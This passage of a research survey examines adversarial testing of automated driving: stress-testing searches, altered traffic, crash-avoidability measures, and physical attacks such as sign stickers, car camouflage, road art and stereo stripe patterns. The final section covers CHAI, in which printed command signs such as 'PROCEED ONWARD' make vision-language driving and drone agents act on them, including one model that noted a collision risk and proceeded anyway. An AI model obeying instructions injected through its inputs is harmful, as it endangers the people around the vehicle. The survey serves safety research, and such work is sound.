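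Here R_E is a fixed bonus and d measures how far the run was from a failure. Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the failure with the highest total reward is the most likely one. The bonus and the penalty have to be large enough that a likely run without a failure never earns more reward than a run with one.

In a simple example, a pedestrian crossing the road usually walks straight, the sideways push at each step follows a bell curve centred on zero, and pushes totalling four standard deviations bring the pedestrian into the car's path. A push of z standard deviations lowers the log-likelihood by z²/2 compared with no push. The end penalty for a run without a crash is 10,000 plus 1,000 for each metre by which the pedestrian misses the car, and the bonus for a crash is zero.

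| Pedestrian's path | Log-likelihood | End penalty | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks straight and misses the car by 2 m | 0 | −12,000 | −12,000 |
| One push of 4 standard deviations | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| Four pushes of 1 standard deviation | −2 | 0 | −2 |

The search picks the four gentle pushes, which are e⁶, or about 400, times as likely as the single violent one.

The end penalty comes from *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, in which Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a car approaching a crosswalk. They replaced the log-likelihood with −log(1 + M), where M is the distance from the average action, measured in standard deviations. In the example, the single push now has a penalty of log 5, or 1.6, and the four gentle ones have a total penalty of 4 log 2, or 2.8, so the search would prefer the single push even though it is 400 times less likely.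 The failures they call "most likely" are therefore not always the most likely ones under their own model of a pedestrian.

Koren and colleagues' simulated car drove at 25 mph and braked for the nearest pedestrian in the road, but ignored anyone still on the kerb. The search controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements, and found a collision in all three starting arrangements. In two of them, the researchers blame a pedestrian who turned towards the car. Only the third crash gave the engineers something to fix. The pedestrian started further back and walked almost straight, and the car braked too late because it had ignored them until they stepped off the kerb.

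Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, had the same trouble in a simulation with two cars and two pedestrians. Pedestrians caused all 25 failures that the standard search returned, typically by moving too close to a car that had already stopped. When the researchers also rewarded the search for finding failures unlike its earlier ones, pedestrians caused 15 of the failures it returned. In four others the lead car braked too little for a pedestrian, and in six the second car came too close to the first.

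In a separate experiment, they counted a crash only if the car had broken the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for safe distances and proper braking. In the crashes the search then found, the car usually broke these rules for more than a quarter of the run. But in the example they show, the car failed to stop because the search had corrupted its sensor readings, so its planner may have made a sensible decision based on false information.

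Lee and colleagues also describe a version that runs two systems side by side and looks for failures that occur in only one of them. This suits an engineer who has just updated the software and wants to know what got worse.

### Changing recorded traffic

Another group of methods starts from ordinary traffic and changes the paths of other cars until the self-driving car crashes. In *AdvSim*, Wang, Pun and colleagues (2021) altered one car's acceleration and steering in real recordings, using a simple physics model of a turning vehicle to convert these changes into a path that a car could drive. They then edited the recorded lidar data to match, so that they could test the whole system and not just its planner.

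The altered path had to avoid the other vehicles and the path the human driver had taken in the recording, so at least one safe route always existed. On average, the four systems tested crashed in about 14% of the original scenes and 33% of the altered ones. However, the test was open-loop, meaning each system received one second of lidar data and committed to a five-second plan.

Rempe and colleagues let their planner make a new plan five times a second. Their method, STRIVE, uses a neural network trained on real traffic that represents each car's future movement as a short list of numbers, z. Small changes to z usually produce another ordinary-looking path. The search minimises the sum

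$$L_{adv} + L_{prior} + L_{init} + L_{coll}$$

The first term falls as another car gets closer to the planner's car. The other terms penalise movements to which the network assigns a low probability, departures from the recording, and collisions between the other cars or with the roadside.

The search largely removes the penalty on unlikely movements for whichever car is about to hit the planner's car. Rempe and colleagues found that crashes were otherwise difficult to produce, because the real traffic contained none. The learned traffic model therefore constrains the car that causes the crash least, although that car still obeys the physics of a moving vehicle.

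*KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) doesn't use a learned traffic model. Its program calculates how a small change in another car's steering or throttle would alter that car's distance from the planner's car, then uses this gradient to reduce the distance. The other cars must stay on the road and not hit each other. The program ignores the planner's reaction when it computes the gradient, but the planner reacts in each new simulation.

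| Method | Planner and test | What keeps the traffic plausible | Crash rate before | Crash rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvSim | P3, lidar, open-loop | Vehicle physics; the recorded human path stays clear | 8.5% | 32.0% |
| AdvSim | NMP, lidar, open-loop | The same | 14.5% | 42.2% |
| STRIVE | Rule-based, exact positions, closed-loop | Vehicle physics and a learned traffic model | 1.2% | 27.4% |
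| KING | AIM-BEV, exact positions, closed-loop | Vehicle physics; cars stay on the road | 17.5% | 82.5% |

The two KING figures come from different routes, and the first includes difficult situations written by hand. Random changes to the traffic already made AIM-BEV crash in 66.7% of the scenarios, so the planner was easy to defeat, and using the gradient raised the crash rate by only about 16 percentage points. KING also made Transfuser, the network from the earlier blur test, crash in at least 80% of scenarios with four other cars.

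### Crashes that no driver could avoid

The main objection to all these rates is that any driver would have crashed in some of the scenes. For example, a planner that fails when three cars box it in has not necessarily made a mistake.

To test whether the crashes were avoidable, Rempe and colleagues added a second search to STRIVE, which keeps the attacker's path and looks for a path that would have saved the planner's car. It found one for 86.8% of the rule-based planner's crashes. In KING, Hanselmann and colleagues instead ran an expert driving program on their scenes, and it could not avoid a crash in about 20% of them. Both checks can count a crash as avoidable when no real driver could have avoided it, because they use information that no driver has. STRIVE's second search knows the attacker's entire path in advance, and KING's expert used privileged information to forecast it accurately.

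A stricter test compares the planner with a reference driver. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) replayed each crash with the attacker's path unchanged but with a model of a careful and competent driver controlling the speed. This model reacts after a delay and can brake but not steer. The planner is considered at fault only if the model avoids the crash. By this measure, the planner was at fault in only 7.3% of the crashes that STRIVE found in the paper's tests, and in 44.8% of those found by SafeSim, a newer method.

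The large difference between 86.8% and 7.3% has several causes. Xiao and colleagues tested a different planner, the reference driver can't swerve, and STRIVE's attackers exceeded physical limits on acceleration or jerk in 36% of time steps. Even so, a crash avoidable only with perfect foresight is much weaker evidence than one an attentive driver could have avoided.

Xiao and colleagues' own method, CARS, did much better. The reference driver could have avoided 88.7% of the crashes it produced. At every step, CARS reselects the nearby car best placed to cause a conflict and controls it with a generative model trained on real traffic. The attacking cars exceeded the physical limits in only 0.04% of time steps. The share of avoidable crashes stayed at 86% or more with two other planners, but fell to 57.5% on German roundabouts, where braking alone often can't resolve a conflict.

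Xiao and colleagues say CARS aims for crashes that are the planner's fault, but the reward they give has no term for the reference driver. It rewards the attacker for approaching and hitting the planner's car. The high share of such crashes probably comes from long, steady approaches that leave time to brake.

Whether a crash counts as avoidable also depends on the choice of reference driver. With two alternative driver models, 79.7% and 97.1% of the crashes were avoidable, and only 73.8% were avoidable under all three models. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) likewise reports that which collisions count as preventable depends strongly on the driver model. Waymo compares its cars with a reference driver called NIEON, whose reaction times come from people who had their eyes on the road when a conflict began. Waymo can make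 the test stricter by shortening that reaction time, according to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022).

Rules about fault have the same sensitivity. For a stationary obstacle, the safe distance under RSS is

$$d = v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v + a\rho)^2}{2b}$$

where v is the car's speed, ρ its reaction time, a the most it might accelerate before reacting, and b its braking. Corso and colleagues set ρ to zero and b to 0.7 times gravity, which gives 9 m at 25 mph. With a reaction time of one second, the distance would be 22 m. If a pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead, the resulting crash could be the car's fault under one setting and not under the other.

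Simpler rules can count far too many collisions as avoidable. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), which uses language models to write crash scenarios, counts a collision as avoidable if, at any instant before it, the car had 5 m of free space to one side or enough clear road to stop. At 50 km/h, the rule's stopping distance is about 16 m, with no allowance for reaction time. Almost every car has that much clear road at some point before a crash, so the rule would often count a crash as avoidable even if another driver caused it by swerving at the last second. The paper treats the measure as weak evidence.

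Researchers can also filter out unavoidable crashes before or during the search. *FREA* (2024) restricts the attacking cars to movements that leave the planner's car a feasible way out. KING and a standard reinforcement learning attacker, which lack that restriction, caused many severe collisions even for an expert driving program. In *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024), only 141 of 3,730 runs contained unavoidable collisions. The share of unavoidable crashes therefore varies widely with the search method, and a raw crash rate is hard to interpret without knowing that share.

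### Newer planners

The planners in these earlier studies were mostly small research systems. A search is harder to run against an end-to-end planner that works from camera images, because the simulator has to draw new, realistic images whenever a car moves. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) draws these images with a generative model and tests the planner in two rounds. The first round records how the planner drives in steady traffic, and the program uses that recording to pick a plausible but dangerous path for a nearby car. The second round repeats the drive with the car on that path. The planner can react to the car, but the path is chosen based on the first drive, so a planner that behaves differently the second time may avoid the danger.

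Other recent methods let the attacker respond during the run. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) steers one chosen car with a generative traffic model. The other vehicles follow a standard car-following model, and non-vehicle road users repeat their recorded movements. *KG-ASG* (2026) first selects a target collision type and the cars that will take part, then computes their paths.

Adversarial traffic may have only a modest effect on planners it wasn't trained against. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) trained adversarial traffic against one planner and then tested a range of others in it, including rule-based, diffusion and transformer planners. Every planner's closed-loop score fell, but the average dropped only from 70.24 to 67.46. The score covers more than collisions, so crashes could still have risen meaningfully. The small drop does suggest that the weaknesses these planners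 share are milder than the ones a targeted search finds in each.

In AdvSim's tests, scenes built against the NMP system made NMP crash 42.2% of the time but made P3 crash only 14.0% of the time. Scenes built against P3 itself made it crash 32.0% of the time.

Much of the closed-loop evidence on the best-known camera-based planners comes from NeuroNCAP, a photorealistic benchmark of near-crash situations such as a stationary car in the lane or a vehicle approaching from the side. People designed these situations in advance, so a search aimed at one planner could well cause more crashes. *CriticalScenes* (2026) reports that SparseDrive crashed in 52.7% of them, while *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports 28.0% for SparseDrive and 37.5% for another planner, DiffusionDrive. The two studies presumably used different versions or settings,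 so only comparisons within each study are reliable.

There is less evidence on planners built from vision-language models. *ReasonBreak* (2026) attacked several that write out their reasoning before they drive, including Alpamayo 1.5. The attacks tried to change the planned path or the written reasoning and did not search over traffic movements. In closed loop, successful attacks added only three or four collisions, and Alpamayo 1.5 was relatively robust. The models left the road so often without an attack that these departures were little use for measuring the attacks' effect. Some attacks hid a failure by pushing a car that was already driving badly onto a different course. With counts this small, *ReasonBreak* is poor evidence either that these planners are safe or that they are easy to defeat.

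### Misleading the forecast

An attacker can also target the car's prediction module. *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker who drives near the target car along a path slightly altered to maximize the error in the car's forecasts. The attack raised prediction error by more than 150% across three models and three datasets, and in case studies it led to unsafe driving decisions.

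*AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) used a more detailed model of vehicle motion to keep the attacker's path realistic. Its attack raised the usual error measures by more than 50% and measures tied to planning by more than 37%. These increases are smaller than Zhang and colleagues', perhaps partly because of the tighter constraint, although the two studies used different sets of models. In simulation, the attack could still make a car drive off the road or into another vehicle.

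An attack can increase prediction error without revealing a flaw in the model. If the attacker's altered path looks like the start of a lane change, the forecast should change too. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025) points out that earlier attacks could change the manoeuvre in this way. It proposes a more direct test, in which the attacker is going to hit the car but the model forecasts a path that misses. This failure is more worrying than a large average error because the forecast gives the planner no reason to brake.

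In Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022), *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, training a prediction model on altered paths improved its predictions under attack by 46% and made them only 3% worse on ordinary data. A planner using this model also had far fewer severe accidents.

### Stopping for nothing

A search that looks only for collisions misses planners that are too cautious, because a stopped car counts as a success. In *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022), Wan and colleagues looked for harmless objects that would make a planner stop or give up a manoeuvre without good reason. They call this a semantic denial-of-service attack, after the attacks that make a website unavailable. The attacker needs no access to the software and can simply leave an ordinary object, such as a cardboard box, where the car will detect it.

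Wan and colleagues' tool, PlanFuzz, needs a definition of "without good reason", since stopping for an object is often correct. They therefore specified conditions under which the planner's decision should stay the same, for example when every added object is clear of the car's route. PlanFuzz adds objects that meet those conditions and measures how close the planner comes to changing its decision. It then keeps adjusting the objects that bring the planner closest to a change.

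PlanFuzz found nine previously unreported weaknesses across three planners from two open-source driving systems, with at least one in each planner. The tests started from 11,912 situations in eight types of driving. Three case studies then tested possible attacks using simulation and recorded sensor data from real vehicles.

A planner that brakes for everything would do well in every collision test described above, so anyone who fixes a planner's crashes also has to watch for unnecessary braking.

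### Training on the crashes

Once a search has found crashes, an engineer can add them to the planner's training. In its full form, this is a contest between a planner π and an adversary f that controls the traffic:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{f \in F} \; J(\pi, f)$$

The adversary searches the allowed traffic behaviours for ones that lower the planner's total reward, the planner trains on them, and the cycle repeats. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) explains that fresh traffic should keep the planner from simply learning a fixed set of scenes. In *CAT* (2023), Zhang, Peng and colleagues had earlier trained driving policies this way and reported safer driving in recorded and adversarial traffic that the policies had not seen.

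*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) derives the best adversary for a version of this contest in which the traffic must stay close to normal:

$$p^*(Y \mid X) \propto p_{prior}(Y \mid X) \, e^{-J(\pi, Y)/\tau}$$

X is the starting situation, Y is what the attacking car does next, and p_prior is how likely that movement is in ordinary traffic. The formula makes a movement more probable if the planner does badly against it. A small τ concentrates on the worst cases, while a large τ keeps more of the variety in ordinary traffic. This resembles adaptive stress testing, which also weighs damage against likelihood, but it produces a range of dangerous movements instead of only the most likely one.

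Most studies stop well short of an endless contest. They collect crashes, retrain or retune the planner and test it again.

| Study | Planner | Test scenes | Crash rate before | Crash rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvSim | P3 | Scenes altered by AdvSim | 32.0% | 17.7% |
| STRIVE | Rule-based | Crash scenes kept out of tuning | 68.6% | 51.4% |
| KING | AIM-BEV | Crash scenes kept out of training | 100% | 28.6% |
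| KING | AIM-BEV | Busy junctions written by hand | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| *CriticalScenes* | SparseDrive | NeuroNCAP | 52.7% | 28.2% |
| *Model-Aware Generation* | SparseDrive | NeuroNCAP | 28.0% | 12.2% |
| *Model-Aware Generation* | DiffusionDrive | NeuroNCAP | 37.5% | 19.2% |

The generated crashes explain only part of the improvement. When Hanselmann and colleagues gave AIM-BEV extra training on ordinary traffic alone, its crash rate on the reserved scenes still fell from 100% to 57.1%. The attackers in those scenes follow fixed paths, so a planner that drives slightly differently may no longer be in the way when they arrive. The hand-written junctions are a better test. Extra training on ordinary traffic didn't reduce the crash rate there, but training on a mixture of ordinary and crash data roughly halved it.

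Training on difficult real recordings reduced P3's crash rate from 32.0% to 21.1%, and adding AdvSim's scenes would account for only the last few points of improvement. DiffusionDrive provides the clearest evidence for training on targeted crashes. Training on adversarial scenes aimed at no particular planner left its crash rate at 38.8%, no better than before, while training on scenes aimed at its own weaknesses lowered it to 19.2%.

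Retraining can also make ordinary driving worse. When Rempe and colleagues tuned their planner on regular and dangerous scenes together, the crash rate in regular traffic rose from 4.6% to 6.0%, and the remaining crashes in the dangerous scenes happened at higher speed. They then gave the planner a second set of parameters for dangerous situations and a learned switch between the two sets. This brought the crash rate in regular traffic back to 4.6%, but the rate in dangerous scenes rose slightly to 54.3%. Tuning could not prevent some crashes, because the planner could not change lanes.

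Open-loop tests are a poor guide to whether retraining has worked. In *CriticalScenes*, UniAD's planned paths improved substantially in open-loop tests, but its closed-loop driving improved only modestly. Retraining DiffusionDrive on untargeted scenes produced its lowest open-loop collision rate but did not improve its closed-loop driving.

The table has no results for a retrained planner facing a new search aimed at it. Reserved crash scenes and NeuroNCAP both test whether the planner has learned something general, but neither adapts to its new weaknesses. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) comes closer by testing trained policies in adversarial traffic. Policies trained only on recorded traffic crashed in 40.3% of the adversarial scenes and 18.7% of the normal ones. The best training method used solvable adversarial scenes, chosen by how much the policy could learn from them, and reduced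 those rates to 31.4% and 11.8%.

A retrained planner's crash rate on scenes built to defeat its predecessor probably understates how often it would crash under a new attack. Wang, Pun and colleagues found that AdvSim's scenes were much less effective against systems they weren't built for, and a retrained planner is in effect a different system.

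## Experiments with printed patterns, projected images and written commands

A simulator can set up every scene afresh, but someone who wants to fool a real camera has to make one object and leave it by the road. The approaching car films that object from 40 metres down to 5, at changing angles and in whatever light there is. A pattern computed for a single photograph often stops working when the distance, angle or light changes.

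### One pattern for many views

The usual remedy is to compute the pattern over many simulated views at once. Anish Athalye and colleagues described this method, expectation over transformation, in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018). For stickers on a stop sign, Wang and colleagues write it as

$$\arg\min_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim S}\left[ L(M(p, O, s, B)) \right]$$

Here p is the printed pattern, O the stop sign, B a background photograph and s the sign's size in pixels, which the program draws at random from a distribution S. The function M puts the pattern on the sign, scales the sign to size s and pastes it into the background. It can also tilt the sign, darken it or shift its colours the way a printer would. The loss L is low when the detector misses the sign. At each step, the program draws a batch of views, averages the loss over them and changes the pattern to lower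 that average. The finished pattern should work in most views, though it may not be the best for any single view.

One of the best-known early attacks, RP2, from Kevin Eykholt and colleagues (2018), uses stickers on a stop sign. They reported a success rate of about 63.5% at distances of up to 30 feet, and Wang and colleagues got 61.0% when they repeated the test with their own copy. ShapeShifter, from Shang-Tse Chen and colleagues (2018), attacked Faster R-CNN, a slower and often more accurate type of detector. The dirty-road patch, from Takami Sato and colleagues (2021), is a dirt-like pattern on the road that targets lane centring, the function that keeps a car in the middle of its lane. It misleads the network that detects lane lines, so a tracker that stores past detections of signs and pedestrians does not protect against it.

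The RP2 test covered distances of up to 30 feet (about 9 metres). A car travelling at 25 mph needs roughly 10 metres to stop even if it brakes hard, so it should already have been braking at every distance tested.

### Why hiding a sign seldom changed the driving

None of the sign attacks that Wang and colleagues tested made their simulated car run a stop sign, mainly because its tracker kept a record of the sign through short gaps in detection. Their measurements also show that the attacks hid the sign less than the headline figures suggest.

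RP2 had the highest average miss rate, with YOLOv2 failing to detect the attacked sign 71.2% of the time. This is the mean over nine distance ranges between 4 and 45 metres, but YOLOv2 never detected even a clean sign beyond 20 metres. The same average for the clean sign was 66.4%, so the stickers added less than five percentage points. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLOv2 detected the attacked sign slightly more often than the clean one.

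YOLOv5 could detect signs from farther away, so its results are more informative about the attacks. The table gives the share of frames in which it missed the sign.

| Distance | Clean sign | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 0% | 8.8% | 16.5% |
| 5–10 m | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10–15 m | 0% | 0% | 4.3% |
| 15–20 m | 0% | 0.3% | 47.2% |
| 20–25 m | 1.3% | 11.8% | 93.4% |
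| 25–30 m | 10.6% | 51.6% | 99.7% |
| 30–35 m | 47.7% | 96.1% | 100% |
| 35–40 m | 74.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–45 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mean | 26.0% | 41.0% | 62.3% |

The original attack worked best where YOLOv5 often missed a clean sign anyway. Wang and colleagues attribute this to S, the distribution of sign sizes. Earlier attacks, including ShapeShifter, sampled sizes uniformly. But a sign of width L at distance D appears s = fL/D pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length. If the car approaches at a constant speed, the sign grows slowly at first and quickly at the end, so the number of frames at each size is proportional to 1/s². While a sign grows from 30 to 416 pixels, about 75% of the frames show it at under 100 pixels. Uniform sampling would draw only 18% of its samples from that range.

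Earlier attackers had also chosen the range of image sizes at which the sign should be hidden without considering the car. Hiding the sign achieves nothing within the car's braking distance or where the detector can't see the sign anyway. A pattern that has to work at every distance also works less well at the distances that matter. In simulation, a pattern that Wang and colleagues computed with RP2 for signs of 30 to 416 pixels hid the sign at most 6.1% of the time between 5 and 20 metres. A pattern computed for 30 to 100 pixels hid it 37% to 81% of the time at those distances.

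Their redesign, SysAdv, draws sizes in proportion to 1/s² and only from the range that matters for braking. They tested six combinations of attack and speed, apparently leaving out three in which the car ran signs even without an attack. The original attacks caused no violations in any combination, while the redesigned ones caused them in 10% to 100% of runs, about 70% on average. Correcting only the distribution gave 20%, and correcting only the range gave 28%.

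The results for YOLOv5 follow from the table above. At 35 mph, when the car needs about 20 metres to stop, the redesigned attack made it run the sign in all ten trials. At 30 mph, when it needs about 15 metres, the attack succeeded in eight. At 20 frames a second, the car captures roughly seven frames between 20 and 15 metres. Apollo's tracker registers the sign after four detections in a row, and the chance of that happening within those frames is about one in five. At 25 mph the attack failed in every trial because it hardly worked between 10 and 15 metres. Adding a term that makes the pattern smoother raised the violation rate at that speed to 10%.

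The redesigned attack on YOLOv5 also worked in about 98% of runs at 35 mph across several braking and tracker settings, including a tracker that drops a sign only after 40 misses in a row. At that speed, the car takes about a second to go from 35 to 20 metres from the sign, which is too short for 40 misses at the frame rate used. The attack presumably kept the tracker from registering the sign in the first place, in which case keeping signs in memory for longer would not help.

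The finding that attacks fooled a component without affecting the driving comes from tests on stop signs. Wang and colleagues also tested a patterned T-shirt that hides a pedestrian from detection. The original version led to collisions in 47% of runs, and their redesigned version did so in 82%. However, they added the shirt to the video digitally and did not report a collision rate for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes.

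The stop-sign result is limited because the attacker had full access to the detector and the simulated car didn't run a commercial system. *RACF* (2026), which used a small indoor car, provides some evidence that the duration of an attack matters on real hardware. An attack on the car's stop-sign detection succeeded in 50% of trials when it lasted half a second, 90% when it lasted one second and 100% when it lasted three. Research on whole systems is no longer rare. *A Taxonomy of System Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models* draws on 21 papers that judged attacks by the failures of the whole vehicle.

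### Camouflage for a whole car

A sticker covers only part of an object and may not be visible from the side, so some attackers cover the entire object. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) designed a texture that makes a full-size Audi harder for other cars to detect with their cameras.

Many current systems combine the images from all their cameras into a grid of numbers that represents the surroundings from above, known as bird's-eye-view features. The object detector and other parts of the system then work from this grid. Lyu and colleagues attack the grid itself, in the hope that the texture will also fool other systems built in the same way. They render each simulated scene twice, once with the camouflaged car and once with no car, and compute the loss

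$$L_{adv} = \operatorname{mean}_{M} \left| B_{adv} - B_{no} \right|$$

where B_adv and B_no are the two grids and M is the region around the car's true position. Lowering this loss makes the grid look as if that stretch of road were empty. The program renders the car from six cameras at once, which keeps the texture consistent between views, and a second term keeps the texture smooth.

Lyu and colleagues used 2,500 simulated scenes to compute the texture to fool one version of BEVFormer. They printed it, stuck it to the real car and recorded 150 samples at various distances and angles. The camouflage hid an average of 51.18% of the cars that the detectors found in normal paint, even though the attack had no access to those detectors.

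That rate is high for a printed attack on unfamiliar models, but several details weaken the result. The other object detectors that Lyu and colleagues list are all versions of BEVFormer, so the texture only had to transfer between closely related models. In simulation, they also tested other types of models that mark out vehicles on the grid. A detection counted only if the predicted box overlapped the true one by at least half, so the detector may have found some of the "undetected" cars but put them in the wrong place. The camouflage did clearly better than earlier textures in simulation, but Lyu and colleagues used those textures as published, and most of them had been computed for detectors that work on single images.

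The effect of the Audi's camouflage on driving is unknown. A tracker could fill in missed detections scattered at random, but a car following another at a steady distance stays at almost the same angle to it for minutes at a time. If the camouflage works from that angle, it could keep working for most of that time.

### Pictures of things that aren't there

Road art can have the opposite effect, by making a system report an obstacle on an empty road. Shuvo and Hossain (2025), in *PHANTOM*, used anamorphic art, the kind of pavement drawing that looks distorted from most places and three-dimensional from one. To make an object of width w and height h appear d metres ahead of a camera mounted at height H, the artist has to stretch the picture over a length L and widen its far edge to W:

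$$L = \frac{d\,h}{H - h}, \qquad W = \frac{w\,H}{H - h}$$

The attack would be awkward on a real road because these formulas require a very large painting. With a camera at 1.5 metres, making an object 1.8 metres wide and 1 metre high appear 8 metres away takes a painting 16 metres long and 5.4 metres wide at the far end, which is wider than most traffic lanes. As the object's height h approaches the camera's height H, both dimensions grow without limit, so the attack cannot depict an object as tall as the camera. A painting of this size would be hard to overlook, although Shuvo and Hossain say people would take the picture for ordinary road markings.

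The researchers tested the illusion only in the CARLA driving simulator, where they placed pictures made from photographs of cars on the road surface and drove towards them at 20 to 50 mph. They used YOLOv2 to search for the pictures' dimensions, then tested the pictures on four other detectors. The illusion began to work within 10 metres. In clear weather, it fooled Faster R-CNN in every frame from about 8 metres, YOLOv5 and SSD from 7, and RetinaNet only at 6. In rain, the car had to be about a metre closer before the illusion worked in every frame.

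The success rate is the share of frames in which the detector reports the painted object, so it measures the detector alone, not the whole driving system. Shuvo and Hossain argue that the car would have to brake so hard that the car behind might hit it. They put the time available at 0.4 to 0.6 seconds at 30 to 40 mph, and at 0.18 seconds at 50 mph. At 20 frames a second, 0.18 seconds is only three or four frames, and Apollo's tracker needs four in a row, so the car might drive over the picture before the detection reached its planner.

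A projector can have the same effect without paint, and the image can disappear within moments. Nassi and colleagues projected images of pedestrians and road signs that driver-assistance systems mistook for real ones, according to *Ghost Attack* (2026), which applies a similar idea to face recognition. Shuvo and Hossain point out that projections work only at night. Researchers have also tested projections and road markings against production cars.

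### Stripes that change the distance

A flat picture shouldn't fool a system that measures depth. Many cars, drones and robots do so with stereo cameras, which are two cameras a short distance apart. An object appears at slightly different places in the two images, and the shift between them, called the disparity, is larger for closer objects. For each pixel x in the left image, the software looks for the shift d that gives the best match in the right image:

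$$d^*(x) = \arg\min_{d} C(x, d)$$

C is the matching cost, which is low when the two patches look alike. *DepthVanish* (2025) explains what goes wrong with a pattern that repeats every s pixels. Shifting it by a whole number of periods makes no difference, so

$$C(x, d) \approx C(x, d + ns)$$

for any integer n, and the software has several equally good matches to choose from. Suppose the cameras are 0.3 metres apart and have a focal length of 1,000 pixels, which makes the distance in metres 300/d. A car 20 metres ahead then has a disparity of 15 pixels. If it carries stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, a shift of 20 pixels matches just as well, and that would place the car at 15 metres. A shift of 10 would place it at 30.

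According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), Sara Rampazzi's team there, working with two Japanese universities, projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a real car. The system behind the car judged part of it to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger automatic braking. Several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models had the same weakness. The university's account shows that the attack is possible, but it gives no success rates, distances or speeds, so it provides little evidence of how reliably the attack works.

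Rampazzi also warns that a fence or any other regularly spaced object can cause the same error without an attacker, so ordinary safety tests could reasonably include striped fences and railings.

The University of Florida team found that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough. *DepthVanish* suggests that the pattern's design matters a great deal. When its researchers repeated a pattern within a small patch 7 metres away, the estimated distance was 7.1 metres. Simple repetition had almost no effect, so they had to optimise the gaps in the pattern as well. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) compared two kinds of printed patch using a ground robot with its cameras at the height of an SUV's. The robot started 10 metres from the patches and stopped at 2. A car at 30 mph would have to start braking before it came within 10 metres, so the test is little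 evidence of what would happen at road speeds.

Camouflage can also mislead stereo systems. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) presents a texture that makes the object it covers merge with the background in the depth estimate. A full driving system tested against the texture missed obstacles and planned faulty paths.

### Signs that give orders

The vision-language models in some newer systems can read text in their camera images. In *CHAI* (short for "command hijacking against embodied AI"), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a model would obey a command on a sign.

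The attacker can't see inside the model but can send it images and knows its standing instructions. In the first stage, a second language model suggests short commands. A program pastes each one into a set of images, records how the target model responds and passes the results back so that the next suggestion can improve. This gives a list of about ten phrases. The program then searches for the best combination of phrase, letter colour and background colour. It tries random combinations, keeps the best ones and draws more combinations like them. The search maximises

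$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[ f(q, g(I_i; \pi)) = y_i \right]$$

where π is the design of the sign, g places it in image I_i, q is the question put to the model f, and y_i is the answer that the attacker wants. The sum counts the images in which the attack works, so this is again optimisation over many views. Burbano and colleagues measured what the extra views are worth. In the drone-landing task, a sign designed for a single image worked 84.4% of the time on that image and 48.4% of the time on new ones. A sign designed for a set of images scored 72.8% and 71.4%.

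Three tasks used still images. DriveLM, a driving agent, prompts a vision-language model with a series of questions about six camera images and then chooses an action. Another system helps a drone choose a roof for an emergency landing. CloudTrack finds a described object, such as a particular police car, in a drone's video. Burbano and colleagues also printed signs for a miniature car with a second miniature car blocking its path. The table shows how often two models gave the answer the attacker wanted, with and without the sign.

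| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, recorded road images with a pasted sign | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Drone landing, simulated images | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| CloudTrack, simulated images | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Model car, printed sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Model car, printed sign beside it | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

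The results in the first three rows come from images that were not used to design the sign. The Decoder's article *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* reports 81.8% for DriveLM, 68.1% for drone landing and 95.5% for CloudTrack. The current version of the paper instead gives 72.8% for landing, and its detailed results for CloudTrack reach at most 92.5%, although its introduction still gives 95.5%.

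None of these tests hijacked a full-size car. Burbano and colleagues digitally added signs to DriveLM's images of real roads, and no vehicle moved in response. They appear to have scored the model car on photographs from its camera; if so, those figures count wrong commands, not collisions. The clearest closed-loop test was a landing in the drone simulator AirSim. The drone always chose the safer of two roofs when there was no sign, but it landed on the other in 92% of runs when that roof had a sign reading "Safe to land". Despite the title of *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, Ismail (2026) also doubts that the attack endangers existing autonomous vehicles yet.

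The model often identified the danger and went ahead anyway. In one test with the model car, GPT-4o's output stated that moving forward could cause a collision, but then interpreted "PROCEED ONWARD" on the obstacle to mean that it was safe. Unlike in attacks that hide a sign, detection worked and the model drew the wrong conclusion, so better perception alone wouldn't fix the problem. GPT-4o was easier to mislead than InternVL, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to GPT-4o's better ability to read text. Both models date from 2024, though, and a newer one might read just as well and be better at judging which instructions to follow.

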